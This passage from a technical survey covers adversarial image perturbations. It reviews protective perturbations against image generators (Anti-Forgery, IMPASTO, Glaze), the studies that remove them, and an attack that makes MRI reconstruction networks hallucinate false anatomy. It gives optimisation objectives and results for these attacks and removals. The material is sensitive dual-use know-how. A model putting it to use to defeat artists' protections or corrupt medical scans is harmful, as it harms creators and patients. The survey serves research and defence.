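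PAT did not train against any of the five attacks, yet its better version withstood all of them on 32.5% of photographs, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. Most of the improvement was against displacement and recolouring attacks, whose changes pixel norms measure badly. An L2 bound wide enough to cover such changes would also admit very visible noise, and training against it would harm the classifier. LPIPS assigns similar distances to attacks that are about equally visible, so one moderate bound can cover them all.

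Training directly against several attacks was less effective than PAT. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on whichever known attack caused the highest loss for each image. This network withstood every attack in the test on 21.4% of images, compared with 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet, and took four times as long to train. But PAT still reduced accuracy on clean images, as hardening ordinarily does. The PAT network classified 71.6% of them correctly, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on several attacks.

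Displacement and recolouring are related to chroma-shift and PerC-AL, and the JPEG attack resembles other attacks on frequency coefficients, so PAT may offer some protection against these methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it against PerC-AL, and SSAH and AdvINN did not yet exist. PAT may still fail against these methods, since LPA reduced the best PAT classifier on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% accuracy, even though that classifier had been trained against a faster version of LPA.

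## From classifiers to image generators

All the attacks described so far aim to change a single output, such as a classifier's label or a detector's verdict, but an image generator produces a whole picture. Most perturbations aimed at generators are *protective*. The owner of a photograph or painting adds one before publishing it, to spoil whatever a generator later makes from it. According to *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a successful perturbation must make the generator's output look distorted or useless to human viewers, and should leave the published picture looking untouched.

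### What the methods take from a classifier

All three attacks depend on a classifier. PerC-AL chooses each step by testing whether the current image fools the classifier, but a generator produces no label to test. AdvINN needs a target class for its loss, and its best target image comes from the classifier's gradient. The hybrid attack lowers the loss of a real-or-fake detector. It also can't protect a photograph from forgery, because it starts from a finished fake, and a protective perturbation must be added before the forger gets the photograph.

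SSAH comes closest to carrying over to image generators, because it needs only a network that turns an image into features, and many generators contain one. Stable Diffusion, for example, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent, a smaller array of numbers on which the rest of the model works. SSAH could push that latent away from the original's while still penalising coarse changes to the image. But its margin of 0.2 suits features that a classifier uses to assign a label, and a latent that has moved equally far may still decode to a good picture. The encoder may also discard some of the fine detail in which SSAH makes its changes.

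The original experiments on these four attacks covered only classifiers and detectors. In the related-work section of *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) list attacks that restrict low-frequency changes, colour distance or the area altered, but call attacking classifiers "fundamentally distinct" from attacking generators. They add that protecting an artist's style takes stronger perturbations, spread over the whole picture.

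Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) say in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that most work on attacks in medical imaging concerns classification, because the misclassification rate makes success easy to measure. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *Make the Most of Everything* that protections built for older face-editing models are hard to apply directly to diffusion models, which produce images by a different mechanism.

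### Objectives without a decision boundary

The most direct objective is to make the generator's output as different as possible from what it would have been:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

$G$ is the generator and $D$ is a distance between two pictures. For a model with an encoder $E$, the owner can instead move the latent towards that of some other picture $y$:

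$$\min_{\delta}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(y)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

PhotoGuard, a 2023 image-protection method, uses a plain grey image as $y$. Glaze, a tool for artists, picks a latent that decodes to a picture in another style and limits LPIPS instead of the L-infinity norm.

A further objective attacks the denoiser, the part of a diffusion model that predicts the noise in a noisy latent. Let $\eta$ be the noise added to the picture's latent, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the text prompt and $\eta_\theta$ the denoiser's prediction. The owner maximises the prediction error:

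$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\eta-\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2 .$$

This is the same quantity that training minimises, so the perturbation makes the picture as hard as possible to learn from.

None of these objectives has a natural stopping point like the label change in an attack on a classifier. If a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 4.0 and "fox" 3.6, the label changes once the attack has closed the gap of 0.4, and DDN or PerC-AL can then start to shrink the perturbation. For a generator that recolours fur in the same photograph, an average change of 2 levels in the output would probably go unnoticed, 20 would look like a poor-quality picture, and 80 would ruin it. More damage is always better for the owner, so the optimiser keeps going until it reaches the limit $\epsilon$, which then largely determines how visible the perturbation is.

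An owner could restore a yes-or-no test by counting the output as spoiled once $D$ passes a chosen threshold. PerC-AL's alternating steps would then work again, but the result would depend on the choice of threshold.

### Why the changes tend to be larger

A tiny change to an image can move it across a classifier's decision boundary and flip its label, even though most of the network's output hardly changes. Attacking an image generator usually takes a larger change to the input, because the output has to change enough for a person to notice.

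Style imitation adds another difficulty. The imitator *fine-tunes* a diffusion model, which means continuing its training on a few new pictures. DreamBooth, a common way of doing this, needs only three to five pictures of a subject. If the perturbation covers only part of a painting, the model can learn the style from the rest. Ahn and colleagues compared protecting the whole picture with protecting a central region, using the FID between the original artworks and the imitations, where a higher FID means better protection. It was 299.1 with full protection and 260.2 with partial protection. A protection that changes only a few textured places, as an attack on a classifier can, therefore leaves clean areas for the model to learn from.

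Unlike someone making a white-box attack on a classifier, the owner also has to guess what the imitator will do. Tang and colleagues note that once someone has fine-tuned a model on a person's photographs, they can use it with prompts the owner never saw. The perturbation may also have to work on another version of the model or with another fine-tuning method.

Flat artwork is the hardest to protect without visible changes. A cartoon face may consist of a few even colours and clean outlines, with no texture to mask a perturbation. Ahn and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They used DISTS, on which lower is better, to measure how much five existing protections altered the published pictures. Scores were 0.151 to 0.181 for paintings and 0.241 to 0.260 for cartoons, although the protection strengths may have differed between the two sets.

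### Anti-Forgery

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind LFAA, tried in *Anti-Forgery* to protect photographs of faces by changing only their colours. They targeted generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the usual tool for changing a person's hair colour, apparent age or expression in a photograph. In a GAN, a generator learns by competing with a second network trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones.

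The method builds on the distort-the-output objective above and runs as follows:

1. Convert the photograph to CIELAB, and leave the lightness channel alone.
2. Add one perturbation to the green-red channel $a$ and another to the blue-yellow channel $b$.
3. Convert the result back to RGB and run the GAN with one of several editing instructions, such as "blond hair".
4. Compute a loss that is low when the output is far from the normal edit or, in another version, close to a useless target such as random noise.
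5. Update both perturbations by gradient descent, clip them to the limit $\epsilon$, and repeat for 500 iterations.

Changing the instruction in step 3 is meant to stop the perturbation from working against only one kind of edit.

The attack works in CIELAB, which was designed around human colour perception, but it only caps the change in each channel and does not minimise a colour difference. The cap is 0.05, and Wang and colleagues do not make the scale clear. If the channels run from 0 to 1, the cap is about 13 CIELAB units. On an ordinary skin tone, a 13-unit change in chroma gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 5, which is visible at a glance by the rule of thumb used earlier. The measured changes averaged about 5 levels per RGB value, almost the same as for PGD. SSIM was better, at 0.953 compared with 0.914, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether viewers noticed the change.

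They evaluated the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with five forgery models. A protection counted as successful if the distance between the spoiled output and the normal one was at least 0.05. PGD and Carlini-Wagner, adapted to the same task in RGB, served as comparisons:

| Forgery model | Task | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Anti-Forgery | Output SSIM, Anti-Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
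| StarGAN | Edit attributes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.251 |
| AttGAN | Edit attributes | 80.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 0.634 |
| Fader Network | Edit attributes | 89.7% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 0.320 |
| Faceswap | Swap identities | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.530 |
| Icface | Transfer expressions | not given | not given | not given | 0.640 |

By the 0.05 threshold, all three methods failed against identity swapping, although Wang and colleagues describe theirs as effective on all three kinds of forgery. In the last column, a lower SSIM means a more disturbed output. By that measure, Anti-Forgery disturbed the identity swaps more than the AttGAN edits, even though its success rate on the AttGAN edits was 85% by the threshold. Because the two measures disagree, only a study of viewers could show which outputs people would reject as fakes.

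The perturbations also transferred poorly. When Wang and colleagues made them on one attribute-editing GAN and tested them on another, Anti-Forgery succeeded at most 35.4% of the time, and Carlini-Wagner usually did slightly better.

The advantage of working in colour showed up when they processed the protected photographs before running StarGAN:

| Processing | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Anti-Forgery |
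|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG | 41.3% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| JPEG, with $\epsilon$ doubled to 0.1 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Gaussian blur, perturbation made with data augmentation | 77.9% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Doubling the limit helped far more than changing the colour space, but Wang and colleagues found that larger perturbations left unnatural artefacts in the photograph. Data augmentation, which presumably means blurring the photograph while making the perturbation, helped even more. Changing the colour space helped even though JPEG discards fine colour detail, probably because the part of the perturbation that survived was coarse.

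They compared four colour spaces with the same method, and CIELAB left the most distortion in the output after JPEG compression (0.058, compared with 0.038 for RGB). HSV, which also separates colour from brightness, came close at 0.053, so this separation may matter more than CIELAB's match with human vision.

A harder test used MagDR, a tool that reconstructs a protected photograph to remove the perturbation. Without MagDR, PGD changed the forged output by about 64 levels and Anti-Forgery changed it by about 82. MagDR reduced these changes to about 9 and 33 levels, though Anti-Forgery's remaining effect could still be visible.

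The spoiled outputs may also be easier for software to detect. One detector recognised 71% of StarGAN's ordinary fakes and up to 88% of those made from protected photographs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forger could weaken the protection by cropping out the background, since the perturbation covers the whole picture.

### IMPASTO

Ahn and colleagues designed IMPASTO as an addition to existing protections such as PhotoGuard. It uses the existing protection's gradient to create a perturbation that is meant to be harder to see.

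**The perceptual map.** IMPASTO gives every pixel a value $M_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 marks the places in which people notice changes most easily. It combines five estimates of visibility, based on brightness, contrast, spatial frequency, local standard deviation and local entropy. The loss then includes the penalty

$$\Big(\sum_i |M_i\,\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Ahn and colleagues use the L-infinity version, which is the largest weighted change. If a change of 5 levels in a sky with $M=0.9$ sets the maximum at 4.5, a patch of grass with $M=0.2$ can change by up to 22 levels without raising the penalty. Unlike a hard mask, the map allows changes anywhere in the picture.

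The best mix of the five estimates differs between artworks, so IMPASTO adjusts their weights for each picture as it runs. Each estimate used alone improved image quality but weakened protection. The adjusted mix gave about the same quality as the best single estimate and weakened protection less, with FID falling from 299.1 to 286.8 instead of 280.8.

**The difficulty map.** Some artworks are much harder to protect than others. For a few, Ahn and colleagues found no difference between imitations made from protected and unprotected copies. Measuring this properly means fine-tuning a model on both versions of every picture, so they use a shortcut. They add a little noise to the latent, let the diffusion model remove it, and compare the outcomes for the original and protected pictures:

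$$M_D=\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(P(x),\,P(x+\delta)\big).$$

$P$ is the short process of adding and removing noise. LPIPS here gives a value for each region. IMPASTO multiplies the perturbation by $M_D$.

The paper explains this map in two incompatible ways. In one passage, a large difference is a sign that the perturbation has survived and the picture is easy to protect. In a later passage, it is a sign that the model easily neutralises the protection, so the region needs more. The formula gives more strength to regions with a large difference, which are the regions that need it least if the first passage is right.

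The perceptual map $M$ has a similar problem. The published procedure uses it in the penalty and also multiplies the perturbation by it. As written, this makes the changes largest where people notice them most. The code may invert the map before multiplying, but the formulas don't include that step.

IMPASTO also penalises LPIPS, weighted by the perceptual map. A second penalty, which Ahn and colleagues credit to Luo and colleagues, applies to changes in the picture's low-frequency content. A third term uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the picture with the text "Noise-free image".

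They added the parts to PhotoGuard one at a time and tested the result on paintings:

| Version | DISTS of the protected painting (lower is better) | FID of the imitation (higher is stronger protection) |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, full strength | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| + perceptual map | 0.171 | 286.8 |
| + LPIPS | 0.163 | 280.4 |
| + low-frequency penalty | 0.163 | 277.5 |
| + CLIP | 0.159 | 279.2 |
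| + difficulty map (full IMPASTO) | 0.157 | 281.0 |
| PhotoGuard, reduced strength | 0.181 | 277.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. An artist willing to accept an FID of about 280 could reduce PhotoGuard's strength and get a DISTS of 0.181. IMPASTO gets a DISTS of 0.157 with slightly better protection.

Adding the low-frequency penalty, an idea borrowed from attacks on classifiers, did not improve DISTS, which stayed at 0.163, and slightly weakened the protection. This result comes from one configuration, in which the penalty was added after two other constraints, so it does not rule out a larger benefit in others.

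A control experiment raises doubts about the perceptual map too. When Ahn and colleagues replaced it with random values, DISTS was 0.170, almost the same as with the real map, but the protection was weaker, with an FID of 278.1. They explain that both maps reduced the overall strength of the perturbation by a similar amount. The improvement in DISTS therefore seems to come from a weaker perturbation rather than from placing it where it is harder to see. Either the map does little to reduce visibility, or DISTS doesn't capture its effect.

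Small differences in FID may mean little. The full method scores 281.0 in one of the paper's tests and 279.3 in another, a gap about as large as the difficulty map's apparent contribution to protection. Ahn and colleagues warn that FID can be inconsistent with so few images, though they find it matches human preferences better than their other scores.

IMPASTO improved DISTS for all five protections on both kinds of artwork, while FID barely changed or rose slightly. Even with IMPASTO, cartoons had DISTS scores of 0.206 to 0.238, worse than paintings had without it. One cartoon result needs checking, because four of the six scores for AdvDM with IMPASTO are identical to those for PhotoGuard with IMPASTO.

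Sixty people compared pictures with the original artwork on view. They chose the better-looking of two protected pictures, one made with IMPASTO and one without, and the worse-looking of two imitations. Ahn and colleagues report that the answers support their method. However, a preference between two protected pictures doesn't show that either looks unaltered, and the researchers themselves say the traces are nearly invisible "unless examined closely".

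IMPASTO's better-hidden perturbation also lost more of its effect when images were processed. At similar image quality, IMPASTO led PhotoGuard by 4.9 points of FID, but by only 1.1 after a slight blur. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to IMPASTO's very weak changes in noticeable regions.

### Whether protective perturbations last

Someone attacking a classifier usually fits the perturbation to a model that already exists. An artist has to protect a picture before the imitator acts. Once the picture is online, the imitator can save it, wait for better tools and try as many as they like.

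*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in this situation, using the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. Annotators compared two imitations, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art, and chose the better one for style or quality. They would choose the imitation made from protected art about half of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

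With simple, widely available image processing, the median artist's score was above 40% for all three tools. Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to get around it. Annotators preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glazed art, apparently because Hönig and colleagues used a different fine-tuning script from the one in Glaze's own evaluation. The results varied widely between artists, and an artist cannot check in advance how well the tool will work for them.

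Glaze's developers had already responded to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) argues that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already well represented in the model's training data. It also criticises the evaluation measures used for IMPRESS and reports that the method damaged imitations of clean images. Hönig and colleagues' results weaken the first argument, because their most effective approach scored similarly for historical artists (42.2%) and for contemporary artists with little presence in the training data (43.5%).

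In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the developers of Glaze confirmed a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with extra resistance. They also said that removing the perturbation often damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Smooth, flat-coloured styles are more vulnerable because removal destroys less of what makes them distinctive. The perturbation is also most visible on flat artwork.

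Hönig and colleagues say that an update cannot help pictures already in circulation, and that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise keep back. Glaze's developers, however, compare their tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful without being permanent, and say that artists understand this. Whether the tool helps an artist depends partly on what that artist would do without it. Artists who would publish anyway gain from any obstacle, though their images lose some quality, while those who publish only because they trust the protection could end up worse off.

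Later work has strengthened the case against relying on these tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise and remove protective perturbations. It detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade, a tool meant to corrupt the training of models that use an artist's work, with no false positives. They report that it was also effective against Glaze and that one model could recognise several protections. People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that viewers found LightShed did not remove Mist effectively, but that a general-purpose image model did better than specialised removal tools overall.

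LightShed also shows that a network can learn to recognise the pattern in a perturbation that people can barely see, particularly when anyone can download the tool that adds it and produce thousands of examples.

### Newer protections

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes LightShed's success as evidence that current protections use only a small, regular subset of the possible perturbations. It proposes exploring less predictable patterns that vary across the picture and adapt to its frequencies. Such patterns might be harder to remove, but they would not necessarily be harder to see.

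Much recent research has focused on disrupting the generator more effectively. Tang and colleagues' DADiff first searches for a text prompt representation that confuses the diffusion model, then uses it to guide the perturbation in the image. The perturbation disrupts the model's *attention* layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other and to the prompt. DADiff also combines gradients from several noise levels in every step, because fine-tuning uses them all. Tang and colleagues report improvements of roughly 10% to 30% over earlier protections when the prompt or the model differs from the one used to make the perturbation. They still limit the perturbation's visibility with an ordinary pixel norm.

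Two protections described earlier show that the hiding techniques have spread unevenly from classifiers to generative models. Uncolorable Examples (2025) applies texture masking to a generative task, but RevINN (2026) uses its invertible network only to protect photographs from classifiers.

### The MRI study

Style protection needs large perturbations, but a study of medical scans found that small ones can be enough for some image generators. An MRI scanner records a body's spatial frequencies, not its pixels. To save time, it usually records only some of them, and software reconstructs the picture from the incomplete data. Many pictures could fit the same measurements, so a neural network fills in the missing information using what it learned from other scans. It can also add a false structure or remove a real one, an error called a hallucination.

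Buğday and colleagues set out to provoke such errors on purpose. They took the network's normal reconstruction, drew a short white line in its centre, and used the result as a target $y_t$. With $z$ as the scanner data, $F$ as the reconstruction network and $m$ as a mask that is 1 around the line and 0 elsewhere, they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{\|m\odot(F(z+\delta)-y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le10^{-6}.$$

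The first term serves to produce the line, and the second to keep everything else unchanged. Like attacks on cosine coefficients, this attack changes frequencies directly, but it changes only the real part of each complex number. The limit of $10^{-6}$ applies to raw scanner data, so it cannot be compared with a limit of 8 levels on pixels.

To check that the perturbation was hard to see, Buğday and colleagues turned the scanner data into pictures with a plain inverse Fourier transform, without a network. They then compared the clean and perturbed versions, both for these plain pictures and for the networks' reconstructions. The table gives average peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher means more alike:

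| Network | Scans | Plain pictures | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, single-coil | 55.6 | 34.2 |
| U-Net | Knee, multi-coil | 50.4 | 28.5 |
| U-Net | Brain, multi-coil | 61.7 | 26.0 |
| VarNet | Knee, multi-coil | 50.7 | 31.7 |
| VarNet | Brain, multi-coil | 60.1 | 41.7 |

A score of 60 means a typical change of 0.1% of the full brightness range, and 26 means about 5%. The networks therefore amplified very small differences. Buğday and colleagues describe some of the results as anatomically plausible, including brain folds that do not exist and changes to the shape of the knee joint. These false details often extended well beyond the line the researchers had asked for.

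Their evidence that the line itself appeared is less clear. They treat final losses of around $10^{-8}$ or below as a sign of success. But losses that small are compatible with reconstruction errors of up to 5% of the range only if the pixel values are tiny, and then a small loss proves little. They judged the pictures on their own, without testing radiologists. They also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, but their experiment used the most harmful perturbation they could find, which random noise is very unlikely to match.

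They also tried to detect the attack by comparing the network's picture with one from an older reconstruction method that does not use a neural network. The older method should not produce the same false structures, so a large disagreement between the two pictures might reveal an attack. But on three standard measures, including SSIM, the scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

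The attacker in this study had advantages that an artist lacks. The network was known and fixed, it processed exactly the data that Buğday and colleagues had perturbed, and nobody compressed or blurred the result or retrained on it. Under those conditions, even a generator can react strongly to a small perturbation. Style protection may therefore need much of its extra strength to survive an imitator's unknown choices, not only because the generator lacks a decision boundary.
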